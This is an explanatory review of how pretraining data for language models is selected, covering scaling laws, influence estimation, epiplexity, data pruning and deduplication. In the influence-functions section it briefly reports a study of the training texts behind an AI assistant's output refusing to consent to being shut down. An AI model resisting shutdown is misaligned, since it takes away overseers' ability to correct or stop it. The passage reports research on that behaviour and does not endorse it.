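# Finding informative pretraining data in advance: methods, tests and evidence at scale

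## What it means for training data to be informative

Data selection is the choice of which texts a language model is trained on and how often each text is repeated. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Pretraining, the first stage of building one, uses trillions of words, most of them from the public web. Developers can collect far more text than they can train on. Many researchers assume that a model learns much more from some documents than from others, and that developers can identify those documents before training.

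### Pretraining, loss and compute

A model's one task in pretraining is to predict the next token from the text so far. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones, and in English they average about 0.8 words each, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, so the loss is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Giving equal probability to each of some 50,000 tokens produces a loss of about 10.8. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), a model with a billion parameters trained on a small sample of the web reached an average loss of 3.37, equivalent to giving the right token a probability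 of about 1 in 29.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. After each batch of text, the training program shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Because a large model can memorise its training text, developers judge it on a held-out test, which is text or exam questions that they keep out of the training set. Keeping test material out takes some care. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the developers tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, missed some because of a bug, and could not afford to train the model again. The target is whatever tasks or text the developers want the model to do well on, and they judge the value of data against it.

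Training a model takes roughly 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and training then takes about four more operations per parameter to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training GPT-3, which has 174.6 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs.

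Loss falls smoothly as N and D grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and described the pattern with a sum of power laws:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the constants and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

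Suppose the budget is 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Putting three ways of spending it into the refitted formula gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 80.8 billion | 323 | 2.61 |
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20 | 2.53 |
| 4 billion | 5.05 billion | 1.3 | 2.63 |

The best of the three has about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their own model, Chinchilla. Later checks support this ratio. Their published formula implied a ratio nearer 70, but Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to an optimiser that had stopped too early, and the corrected fit gives about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that the original model sizes could be interpreted in three ways, which differed by up to 15.2%, and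 that the ratio stayed near 20 under all of them.

Twenty tokens per parameter is only a rule of thumb. The best token ratio changes with how the tokenizer splits text, whereas *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports a nearly constant ratio of bytes to parameters. The token ratio may also depend on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better data called for fewer tokens per parameter. The rule is also meant only to minimise training loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often deliberately train small models far past the ratio because small models are cheap to run. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

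The formula can also be used to express the benefit of better data as an equivalent amount of compute. Doubling the tokens for the one-billion-parameter model doubles the compute and lowers the loss by about 0.08; the next doubling lowers it by only 0.06. If a selection method lowered loss on the same test by 0.08 with no extra tokens, a developer using the ordinary data would need about twice the compute to match it, so the method would have a compute multiplier of about two.

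### The pool

The pool is all the text a developer could select training data from. For web text, it usually begins with the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and releases a new crawl about once a month. The October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages (Common Crawl's announcement), and the whole archive has more than 300 billion. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the archive contains 130 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 100 to 260 trillion. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted a pool near the top of that range from every crawl before 2023, with 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. They released it as part of DCLM, a public testbed where researchers compete to build the best training set under a fixed training procedure.

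A typical pipeline keeps very little of such a pool. Li and colleagues' training set has 3.8 trillion tokens, a retention rate (the share of the pool's tokens that a filter keeps) of 1.6%. Mohri and colleagues applied the same steps to a random sample of the pool and recorded how much text remained at each stage. Keeping only English left 28.2% of the tokens. Adding the other simple cleaning rules reduced that to 13%, and removing duplicates and then applying a quality classifier reduced it to 2.1%.

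Developers have to select pretraining data because their compute is limited. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a compute-optimal run on 216 trillion tokens would need a model of 10 trillion parameters and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, over 40,000 times what GPT-3 used. Actual runs are much smaller. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model pretrained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly a twentieth of the DCLM pool, allowing for different tokenizers. A training set of that size has to leave out most of the web. Going by Mohri and colleagues' sample, choosing documents at random would fill about seven-tenths of it with text that the English filter rejects.

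GPT-3's training data is an early example of more deliberate selection. Brown and colleagues started with 41 monthly crawls from Common Crawl, totaling 45 terabytes of compressed text, and ended with 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. They trained a simple classifier to tell curated text (Wikipedia, books, and pages from a collection called WebText) from raw Common Crawl, and used it to score every crawled document between 0 and 1. They kept a document if a random draw from a Pareto distribution with exponent 9 exceeded one minus its score, so its chance of being kept was (2 − score)⁻⁹. That chance was 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5, and 0.2% for 0. They made the selection random so that it would include some documents unlike the curated ones.

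They also set by hand how often each source would appear. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl. They accepted some repetition, despite its diminishing returns, to train more on text they considered better.

### Three claims about unequal data

Villalobos and colleagues write that "not all public human text data is created equal", and few people in the field would disagree. Their working definition, which they call fairly vague, is that one dataset is of higher quality than another if training on it gives better performance at a similar size. But by that definition one learns the quality of a dataset only after training on it. The slogan bundles together three claims, any of which could fail while another held:

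1. Examples differ in value for a given target.
2. Someone can recognise the difference before training the model on them.
3. The advantage persists as models and budgets grow.

A model learns more from some documents than from others. This is obvious for extreme cases, such as a page of random letters, but less so for ordinary documents. Li and colleagues held the architecture, the training code and the number of tokens fixed, and changed only the details of the quality filter. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, ranged from 35% to 44%. How informative a document is also depends on what the model is meant to do. Models trained on the final dataset did well at language understanding and poorly at code and mathematics, which Li and colleagues attribute to having designed the dataset with language understanding in mind.

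"Informative" is a slippery word here, because in ordinary information theory the most informative text is the least predictable, and by that measure a file of random passwords beats a textbook. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two. Among all programs that can run within a given time limit, take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data:

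size of the program + expected size of the data, given the program

Epiplexity is the size of the program, and it measures the structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from the data. The remainder is time-bounded entropy, which is noise to that learner. Repetitive code has little of either. A configuration file full of random keys has a lot of noise and almost no structure, while the source code of a working algorithm has a lot of structure. A rough way to measure epiplexity is to train a model on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. The loss on random keys soon stops falling, so this area is small.

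What counts as structure depends on the learner's compute, so a large model can learn from text that is effectively noise to a small one. Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure is useful, and a model may extract a great deal that doesn't help with the target task. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) has since used epiplexity to choose among domains of text, but the measure still covers only how much there is to learn, which is one part of the data's value.

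Valuable documents are hard to recognise in advance. Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality had only limited value in identifying good training data. Keeping the pages that other pages link to most gave a worse model than leaving that filter out. These failures show that a plausible sign of value can be wrong, not that all documents are equally valuable.

The evidence is mixed on whether a dataset's advantage persists as models grow and train for longer. In Li and colleagues' experiments, datasets that did better with small models mostly did better with 7-billion-parameter models too. Mohri and colleagues, working with a sample of only 670 million tokens, found that unfiltered text overtook all five filtered versions once the models were large enough and trained for long enough. The two studies differed greatly in how much text was available relative to the length of training.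 In Li and colleagues' DCLM experiments, every pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the model will train on, so a strict filter still leaves a fair amount of fresh text. Mohri and colleagues' models went through a small pool many times, so the only fresh text left was what the filter had removed.

### What "in advance" can mean

Recognising good data in advance can mean four things, depending on what the person choosing has to go on.

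Judging a document by its text alone takes the least compute. One common rule keeps a document only if common English words such as "the", "of" and "with" occur in it at least twice; it kept half of Mohri and colleagues' sample. The result of such a rule doesn't depend on the model to be trained, so it can be reused for other models, but it doesn't account for which documents would help a particular model.

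A second source is a model trained earlier. Li and colleagues tried using a 154-million-parameter model, trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, to measure how predictable each web document was, and kept the predictable ones. This filtering happens before the main training run, but it requires training the smaller model first.

Developers can also train small models on several candidate datasets, compare the results, and train the large model on the dataset that did best. In DCLM, training a model with 412 million parameters takes 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and training one with 6.9 billion takes 5.7 × 10²¹, so one large run uses as much compute as nearly 300 small ones. This method compares whole datasets and doesn't score individual documents.

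Finally, a method may rely only on the model being trained. At each step, the training program estimates which of the next candidate examples would help most and uses those. It chooses them only moments in advance, but unlike the other approaches, it can account for a page being useful early in a run and redundant later.

### The selection problem

Let P be the pool, S the training set, and A(S, N, D) the model that results from training N parameters on D tokens drawn from S. Let ℓ be the loss on the target and C the compute budget. The task is to

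choose S ⊆ P to minimise ℓ(A(S, N, D)), subject to 6ND ≤ C.

If D is larger than S, the run trains on S for more than one epoch. Filtering is a form of data selection that only includes or excludes each example, while data selection in general also sets how often each one appears.

Which data are best depends on the budget C. Mohri and colleagues study the case with no budget limit, asking for the lowest loss that a dataset can give at any model size and any length of training. A small, clean dataset may give a lower loss than its alternatives under a tight budget but a higher one when the budget is unlimited.

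Comparisons between methods also depend on what the compute budget covers. Most studies use a matched-training comparison, which gives every method the same training compute and leaves out the compute used for selection. A total-budget comparison counts selection and training against one budget, and the difference can be large. Making predictions without adjusting parameters takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token. Running the 154-million-parameter judge over the whole 7.85-trillion-token pool that DCLM provides for its 6.9-billion-parameter model would therefore take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, over two-fifths of the compute needed to train the model.

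Nobody can solve the problem by trying every subset. A pool of 200 billion documents has 2 to the power of 200 billion subsets, a number about 60 billion digits long, and testing each subset would take a training run. Removing one document at a time and retraining, to measure each document's influence (the change in target loss from adding or removing it), would take far fewer runs but is still infeasible. DCLM's smallest run takes 26 hours on one H100, a processor used for AI training, so 200 billion such runs would take about 600 million processor-years.

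So every practical method uses a proxy for informativeness. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes each method as a utility function, which assigns a value to each piece of data, and a selection mechanism, which uses those values to choose the training set. For GPT-3, the utility was a classifier's score, and the mechanism was a random draw that favored documents with higher scores.

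Scoring documents one at a time can mislead because the influence of a group of documents is not always the sum of their individual influences. Suppose the pool contains two copies of the only good tutorial on some subject. Removing just one copy changes almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero, and a method that ranks documents by influence might discard both.

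## Testing whether examples differ in value

The most direct way to find out what one example is worth is to train the model twice, with the example and without it, and compare the losses on the target. Let S be the training set, z the example, and ℓ(S) the target loss of a model trained on S. The leave-one-out influence of z is

I(z) = ℓ(S without z) − ℓ(S)

A positive value means that the example helped, since the model does worse without it.

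The number of training runs is one obstacle, and randomness is another. Two runs on identical data end at slightly different losses, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Suppose the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing one document changes it by 0.000001. It would take about 200 million runs with the document, and as many without it, to make the standard error of the estimated change as small as the change itself. Researchers therefore estimate influence from the gradients of a single run.

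### Estimating influence from gradients

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on the example and g_T the gradient of the loss on the target. In the simplest form of training, stochastic gradient descent, one step on z moves the parameters from θ to

θ′ = θ − η g_z

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the change in target loss is roughly each slope times the distance moved, added up over the parameters:

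ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ) ≈ g_T · (θ′ − θ) = −η g_T · g_z

So the target loss falls by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. The step helps with the target if the dot product is positive and hurts if it is negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the same derivation.

Take a model with three parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and a target gradient of (3, −1, 2):

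| Example | Gradient | Dot product with target gradient | Estimated fall in target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1) | 6 + 0 + 2 = 8 | 0.08 |
| B | (−1, 2, 0) | −3 − 2 + 0 = −5 | −0.05 |
| C | (4, 6, −3) | 12 − 6 − 6 = 0 | 0 |

Training on B would make the model worse at the target. C has the largest gradient, so it would change the model most, but its effects on the target cancel out.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned this estimate into a method called TracIn, which sums η g_T · g_z over every step at which the model trained on z. The practical version uses gradients from a limited number of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training.

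TracIn and leave-one-out influence can disagree. For the duplicated tutorial described earlier, leave-one-out influence is near zero for both copies, while TracIn gives most of the credit to the copy the model trained on first. TracIn's derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Large models train on batches of many examples, usually with optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps, so an example's effect depends partly on the other examples in its batch and on earlier batches.

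### How unequal the measured values are

The best-known measurements in large models come from Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023). In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, they estimated the influence of training sequences on models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied this way had 300 million parameters.

An influence function estimates how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted slightly more. It replaces the simple dot product with

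g_T · H⁻¹ g_z

where H is a matrix describing how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Where the loss curves sharply, the other training data hold the parameters in place and one example can barely move them. This can change the ranking. Suppose, in the example above, that the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the third parameter as along the other two. Dividing the third product by ten gives 6.2 for A, −5 for B and 5.4 for C, so C goes from worthless to nearly as good as A.

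For a large model, H is far too big to compute, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it layer by layer. In tests on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, the approximation was more accurate than the plain dot product. The sequences that the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to the text they were supposed to explain.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" estimated how much individual training sequences influenced each of eight passages of model output, such as an AI assistant refusing to consent to being shut down. For each passage, it scored more than five million sequences of 512 tokens. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, meaning that a few sequences scored far above the rest. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence,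 depending on the passage.

Even so, no single sequence mattered much. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means adding one more copy of the sequence would raise the passage's probability by about 11%. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these outputs from many sequences together.

The most influential sequences also depended on the size of the model. For the 810-million-parameter model, the texts that most influenced its response to the shutdown passage shared phrases such as "continue existing", and one of them was about Israeli coalition politics. The most influential sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

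These figures are estimates, and nobody has checked them by retraining. The classical theory assumes that training has reached a unique optimum, which never happens with large models. Grosse and colleagues therefore compared their scores with the result of adjusting the finished model to fit one example better while keeping it close to its original state. They did not test how well that result matches what happens in real training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, later found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blamed errors in approximating H, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence functions, because parameters can change without changing behavior. The evidence is therefore stronger for the heavy tail than for any particular percentage.

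Some examples appear to do harm. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) estimates each example's contribution during training using the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff. In a run on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code, 16% of the text had a negative value. This included plainly bad text, such as pages of meaningless numbers, but also some that looked normal. The paper attributes the normal-looking text's negative value to a mismatch with the validation text, so those pages might have had a positive value with different validation text.

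### How influence shifts during training

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, tried to avoid choosing a target at all. They score an example by how far it moves the model towards the parameters it will have at the end of the run. If θ* is the final set of parameters and Δ is the change made by one batch, the squared distance to θ* falls by

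2Δ · (θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

The first term rewards a step in the right direction, and the second penalises a long step. To divide this among the examples in the batch, they give example k, whose own part of the step is Δₖ, a contribution of

2Δₖ · (θ* − θ) − Δₖ · Δ

Suppose the model has two parameters and must still move by (4, 2) to reach its final position. One example pushes it by (1, 0) and another by (−1, 1), so the batch moves it by (0, 1). The first example contributes 8 − 0 = 8 and the second contributes −4 − 1 = −5. The total is 3, which matches the fall in squared distance from 20 to 17. Nishida and colleagues call examples like the second one opponents, because they push the model away from its final position.

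Nishida and colleagues applied the measure to 18 training runs from Pythia and PolyPythia, two public families of models trained on the Pile. Six runs cover sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the other twelve repeat two of the smaller sizes with different random seeds. Each run has 154 public checkpoints. For each interval between checkpoints, they sampled 1,000 of the 2,048-token sequences the model had trained on and estimated their contributions from the saved parameters. To check these estimates, they retrained parts of the smallest model's run and saved the parameters at every step. The correlation between estimated and exact contributions was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

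The main results come from the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which trained for 143,000 steps:

- The average contribution peaked at around step 40,000 and then declined.
- Opponents made up no more than about 1% of examples for most of the first 70,000 steps. Their share rose to about 6% by step 90,000 and to 8–10% near the end.
- Difficult text mattered most in the middle. Nishida and colleagues sorted the examples into fifths by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, using the finished 12-billion-parameter model as the judge. The hardest fifth's share of the total contribution rose from about 20% to 25% in mid-training, while the easiest fifth's fell from 20% to 15%.
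- The most useful subjects changed. Early on, the bottom 5% of examples included many texts about science and computing. Later, science and computing became more common in the top 5%, and literature became more common at the bottom.

The printed samples fit this pattern. Around step 5,000, one of the top contributors was a rambling interview transcript. Around step 107,000, a passage on simulation parameters was near the top and a scene from a novel was near the bottom.

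Nishida and colleagues rescaled the raw contribution scores in each interval to run from zero to one before adding them up to get the shares in the perplexity result. The shares therefore depend partly on how bad the worst example in each sample was, and the direction of the shift is more informative than its exact size.

The results also vary with model size. In models with 410 million parameters or more, the bottom 5% changed in broadly similar ways. In the two smallest models, science and computing became more common in the bottom 5% late in training, perhaps because small models go through the same phases more slowly. The top 5% followed similar paths in the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models, but no trend held across all six sizes. Changing the random seed made less difference, except in one run where training had failed.

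Replacing the final checkpoint with another one can change the ranking substantially. The rank correlation with the original scores was 0.997 with step 140,000 as the endpoint, 0.57 with step 120,000 and −0.55 with step 30,000. The test's design partly explains the negative correlation, because four of the five intervals compared come after step 30,000, where moving towards that endpoint means going backwards through training.

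This measure can't show that an example made the model more capable, because the final parameters are only where training stopped. If a model were trained entirely on spam, the spam that moved it towards its final parameters would score well. Distance between parameters is also a poor guide to behavior, because networks with very different parameters can compute the same function. An opponent late in training may be teaching the model something useful that later data overwrites. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, also object that progress towards the final parameters does not prove progress in any particular ability. Nishida and colleagues did not change the data mixture to see whether a model would improve.

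They also scored the same training examples against a target, using dot products in the style of TracIn and four held-out sets of text: literature, science, computing and hobbies. The rankings depended heavily on which set they used. With science as the target, science texts were strongly overrepresented at the top early in training, whereas the measure without a target had placed many of them at the bottom at that stage. With literature or hobbies as the target, science and computing texts were overrepresented at the bottom early on. The shift from literature to science did not consistently reappear.

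### Surprise and learnable structure

Some text that a model finds surprising has little training value, so the result for difficult text is not a reason to train on whatever has the highest loss. For example, a model's loss on new random strings stays high however many it has seen. The gradients are still large, since the model can always reduce its loss on a string by memorising it, but they have no consistent relation to the target. Like example C, a random string changes the model a great deal but leaves the target loss about the same.

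Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure, to tell such noise from text that is hard to predict because there is much to learn. In one of their experiments, they trained language models on the output of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The model saw a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. All of the rules are equally short, but they gave very different results:

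| Rule | Behavior | Training loss | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | Doesn't fall | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Falls slowly and keeps falling | High |

A model with unlimited compute could work out rule 30 and predict its output exactly, but the output is noise to a model with an ordinary compute budget.

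Finzi and colleagues also found that the order of information within each example matters. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final board and the other with the final board followed by the moves. The second format was harder to predict, so its loss was higher, and it also had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it still did as well on chess puzzles as models trained on the first format, and they were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

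Finzi and colleagues' larger claim is that data with more epiplexity tends to produce models that do better on new tasks, though they stress that this is not guaranteed. Their evidence from language data came from an existing experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. A selection method called ADO, which favors sources whose loss is falling fastest, had beaten ordinary sampling, and they found that its training data had higher epiplexity.

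*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by an overlapping group of researchers, tests the claim more directly. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile and compared epiplexity with average accuracy on seven tasks. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five data points, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.99.

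They also found that a model trained only on the Pile's largest part, a collection of ordinary web pages, beat ADO. A method can look good on the Pile just by choosing more web pages, so the earlier ADO result is weaker evidence for epiplexity. On a more balanced collection, choosing sources by predicted epiplexity gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model an average accuracy of 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for ADO and 42.2% for sampling sources in proportion to their size. At 124 million parameters, choosing by predicted epiplexity tied with ADO.

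In another experiment, one model wrote training text for a second model under three different rewards. A reward for predictable text produced heavy repetition, with 47% of four-token sequences repeated. A reward based only on how much the second model learned from the current batch led to near-noise, with a perplexity of 170, against 25 for real text. A reward based on epiplexity, measured over all the text written so far, avoided both problems and gave a perplexity of 58. After fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks, the second model scored 76.7 with the epiplexity reward, 76.3 with the near-noise and 75.9 with the repetitive text. These gaps were small relative to the variation between seeds, so although epiplexity clearly produced more natural text, there is little sign that the text was more valuable.

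In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) built two artificial datasets to show that data with more total structure can be less useful for a task. Each sequence has a long background and a short ending, and the task depends only on the ending. Dataset A has an elaborate, repetitive background, but its endings follow the relevant rule in just 10% of sequences. Dataset B has a simpler background, and its endings follow the rule in 95%. Li trained a small model on each dataset, then altered the background patterns and tested how well a simple classifier could do the task using the model's internal states. A scored higher on a measure meant to reflect total structure for all three random seeds. B did better on the task for two seeds, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and worse for the third, by 0.6 points. When Li gave both datasets the same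 number of endings that follow the rule, the difference on the task almost disappeared, but A still scored higher on the structure measure.

The logic applies to any measure that ignores the target, but the experiment does not directly test epiplexity. Li's score is essentially the lowest loss the model reaches, and repetitive text can have both low loss and low epiplexity.

### Value in the company of other data

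The target and the stage of training both affect what an example is worth, and so does the rest of the training set. Matlin and colleagues build all of this into their definition. They write the value of a change to the data as

Δ_f(a | θₜ, w, Bₜ)

which is the change in a performance measure f caused by the data change a, given the current parameters θₜ, the data mixture w and the remaining training budget Bₜ. Text that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it, and text that was useless before may start to help once the model has learned what it presupposes. They also separate three questions that a single influence score tends to blur: what happens if a document is removed, if it counts slightly more, and if the whole mixture changes. An estimate that answers one of these may be wrong for the others.

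Scoring whole documents can hide important differences between the passages in them. For example, Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model back to its training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Many high scores came from common function words or from a few odd tokens in harmless documents. Penalising small clusters of tokens during training, about 2% of all tokens, cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

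Examples differ in value, often by a lot, but an example's value always depends on the target, the point in training and the other training data. A filter that gives each document one permanent score has to average over these conditions, so it can work only to the extent that the ranking of documents stays similar when the conditions change.

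## Removing redundant examples

A good document can add little when the training set already covers its contents, as with the second copy of the tutorial described earlier. The strongest theoretical case for data selection starts from this kind of redundancy. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) note in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that error usually falls as a power law of the amount of data, with a small exponent. Cutting a model's error from 3% to 2% can take ten times as many examples. If so much extra data helps so little, most of it must repeat what the model has already learned, and anyone who could pick out the examples that don't could train on far less data.

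### A case simple enough to solve

Sorscher and colleagues worked out the possible savings for a perceptron, a very simple classifier. It multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if negative. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights T and labels random inputs. Another, the student, must recover the teacher's weights from the labelled inputs. The student's error rate is the angle between the two sets of weights, divided by 180°.

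The pruning procedure has four steps:

1. Train a probe, which is a student that sees the whole dataset for only a short time.
2. Compute the margin of each example, y(J · x), where x is the input, y its label and J the probe's weights. A small margin means that the example is close to the boundary between the two answers, and so is hard.
3. Keep the fraction f of examples with the smallest margins.
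4. Train a new student from scratch on those examples.

Suppose the teacher's weights are (1, 0), so the label is the sign of the first number, and the probe has found these weights exactly. The inputs (3, 1) and (3, −1) are easy, with margins of 3, while (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1) are hard, with margins of 0.2. A student that gets both easy inputs right could have weights pointing anywhere within 72° of the teacher's, while one that gets both hard inputs right must be within 11°. With only one example, the easy input is more useful. The natural guess is to point the student's weights straight at the example, which leaves them 18° off with (3, 1) and 79° off with (0.2, 1).

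The same holds in many dimensions. Keeping the hardest examples beats choosing at random when data is plentiful relative to the number of parameters. It does worse than random when data is scarce, and keeping the easiest is then better. Easy examples give the student a rough direction, and hard ones help only once it has that direction.

With randomly chosen examples, the student's error is inversely proportional to their number. If a fixed fraction is kept, such as the hardest 20%, the error falls exponentially at first but then settles into the same power law. If the fraction kept instead shrinks as the dataset grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Each new example in a random sample eventually gives the student almost no information, but under ever stricter pruning each one continues to supply about 1 nat (1.4 bits). This requires an ever larger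 pool, since only a large pool contains many examples very close to the boundary.

All this assumes a perfect probe. If the probe's weights are slightly wrong, the examples closest to its boundary may not be close to the teacher's. If the probe is off by 10°, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further benefit, and the power law returns. At 20°, this limit is 46%.

### Results with images

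Sorscher and colleagues then tested the predictions on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best strategy switched from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones as the dataset grew, as the theory predicted. Error fell faster than a power law on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and the much larger ImageNet when they pruned larger datasets more strictly. This again depended on the quality of the score. On SVHN, error followed a power law when the probe had trained for only four epochs, but fell faster when it had trained for 40.

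They also compared scores on ImageNet. A model trained on all of it had the right label among its top five guesses 90.8% of the time. Some of the results for smaller training sets were:

| Score used to find hard images | Keeping 80% | Keeping 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| Memorization: how much the model's answer for an image depends on having trained on it | 90.7% | 89.0% |
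| Prototypes: distance from the center of the nearest cluster | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| EL2N: size of one model's error early in training | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| DDD: how many of ten different models get the image wrong | 89.1% | 88.5% |

Using the best scores, a fifth of ImageNet could be discarded with almost no loss of accuracy, but DDD did worse than random selection at that level, and no score allowed 40% to be discarded without a loss. Small differences in accuracy mean little, since random selection did slightly better with 80% of the images than with 90%. All the scores also made the classes more unequal in size, which lowered accuracy until Sorscher and colleagues partly rebalanced them.

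In the experiment most like language pretraining, models pretrained on half of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 did as well as models pretrained on all of ImageNet.

In text, the hardest examples include noise such as random strings. In *When Less Is More*, Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) ranked web text by perplexity and by versions of EL2N and memorization. Perplexity, the simplest of the three, worked best, and keeping the text with mid-range perplexity gave the best results. Models trained on as little as 30% of the text beat a model trained on all of it.

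### Exact and near copies

Most pipelines begin by removing exact copies. A program computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. It can do the same for paragraphs or sentences. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) recommends removing duplicates before splitting off the test set, so that no copy of a test document stays in the training data.

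Near copies take more work. The 200 billion documents in the DCLM pool form 2 × 10²² pairs, too many to compare. The standard approach, according to *SEDD* (2025), which describes a fast version for graphics processors, is MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing:

1. Turn each document into a set of short word sequences. The similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either.
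2. Give every sequence a random-looking number using a hash function, and record the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity.
3. Repeat with, say, 100 hash functions, and split the results into 20 groups of five.
4. Compare two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one group.

Two documents with similarity s pass the last step with probability 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰. This probability is over 99.9% for a similarity of 0.8 and about 5% for 0.3, so the program finds nearly all close copies while skipping most unrelated pairs.

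Copies that deduplication misses can waste a lot of compute. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on data in which repeated documents made up 10% of the tokens, and varied the number of distinct documents in that 10%. Loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a 34-million-parameter model, the worst case was about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times, and the model could have reached the same loss on unrepeated data with 19% less compute. For a 344-million-parameter model, the worst case was 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times, and the saving would have been 33%. These percentages depend on a scaling law fitted to only six runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the peak at intermediate repetition as the firmer result. The peak may occur because a model can memorise a tiny set using little of its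 capacity and barely memorises a huge one, while a set in between takes up a lot of its capacity.

### Clusters of similar documents

MinHash misses documents that have the same meaning but different wording. SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for these with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network produces for each document so that similar documents get similar lists. It groups the embeddings into clusters, compares the documents within each cluster, and keeps only one from each group that is too similar. With 100 million documents in 10,000 equal clusters, comparing only within clusters reduces the number of pairs to compare from 5 × 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10¹¹. The method also works for other media. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) used it on video, kept the copy with the highest resolution, and removed about 30% of the training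 data.

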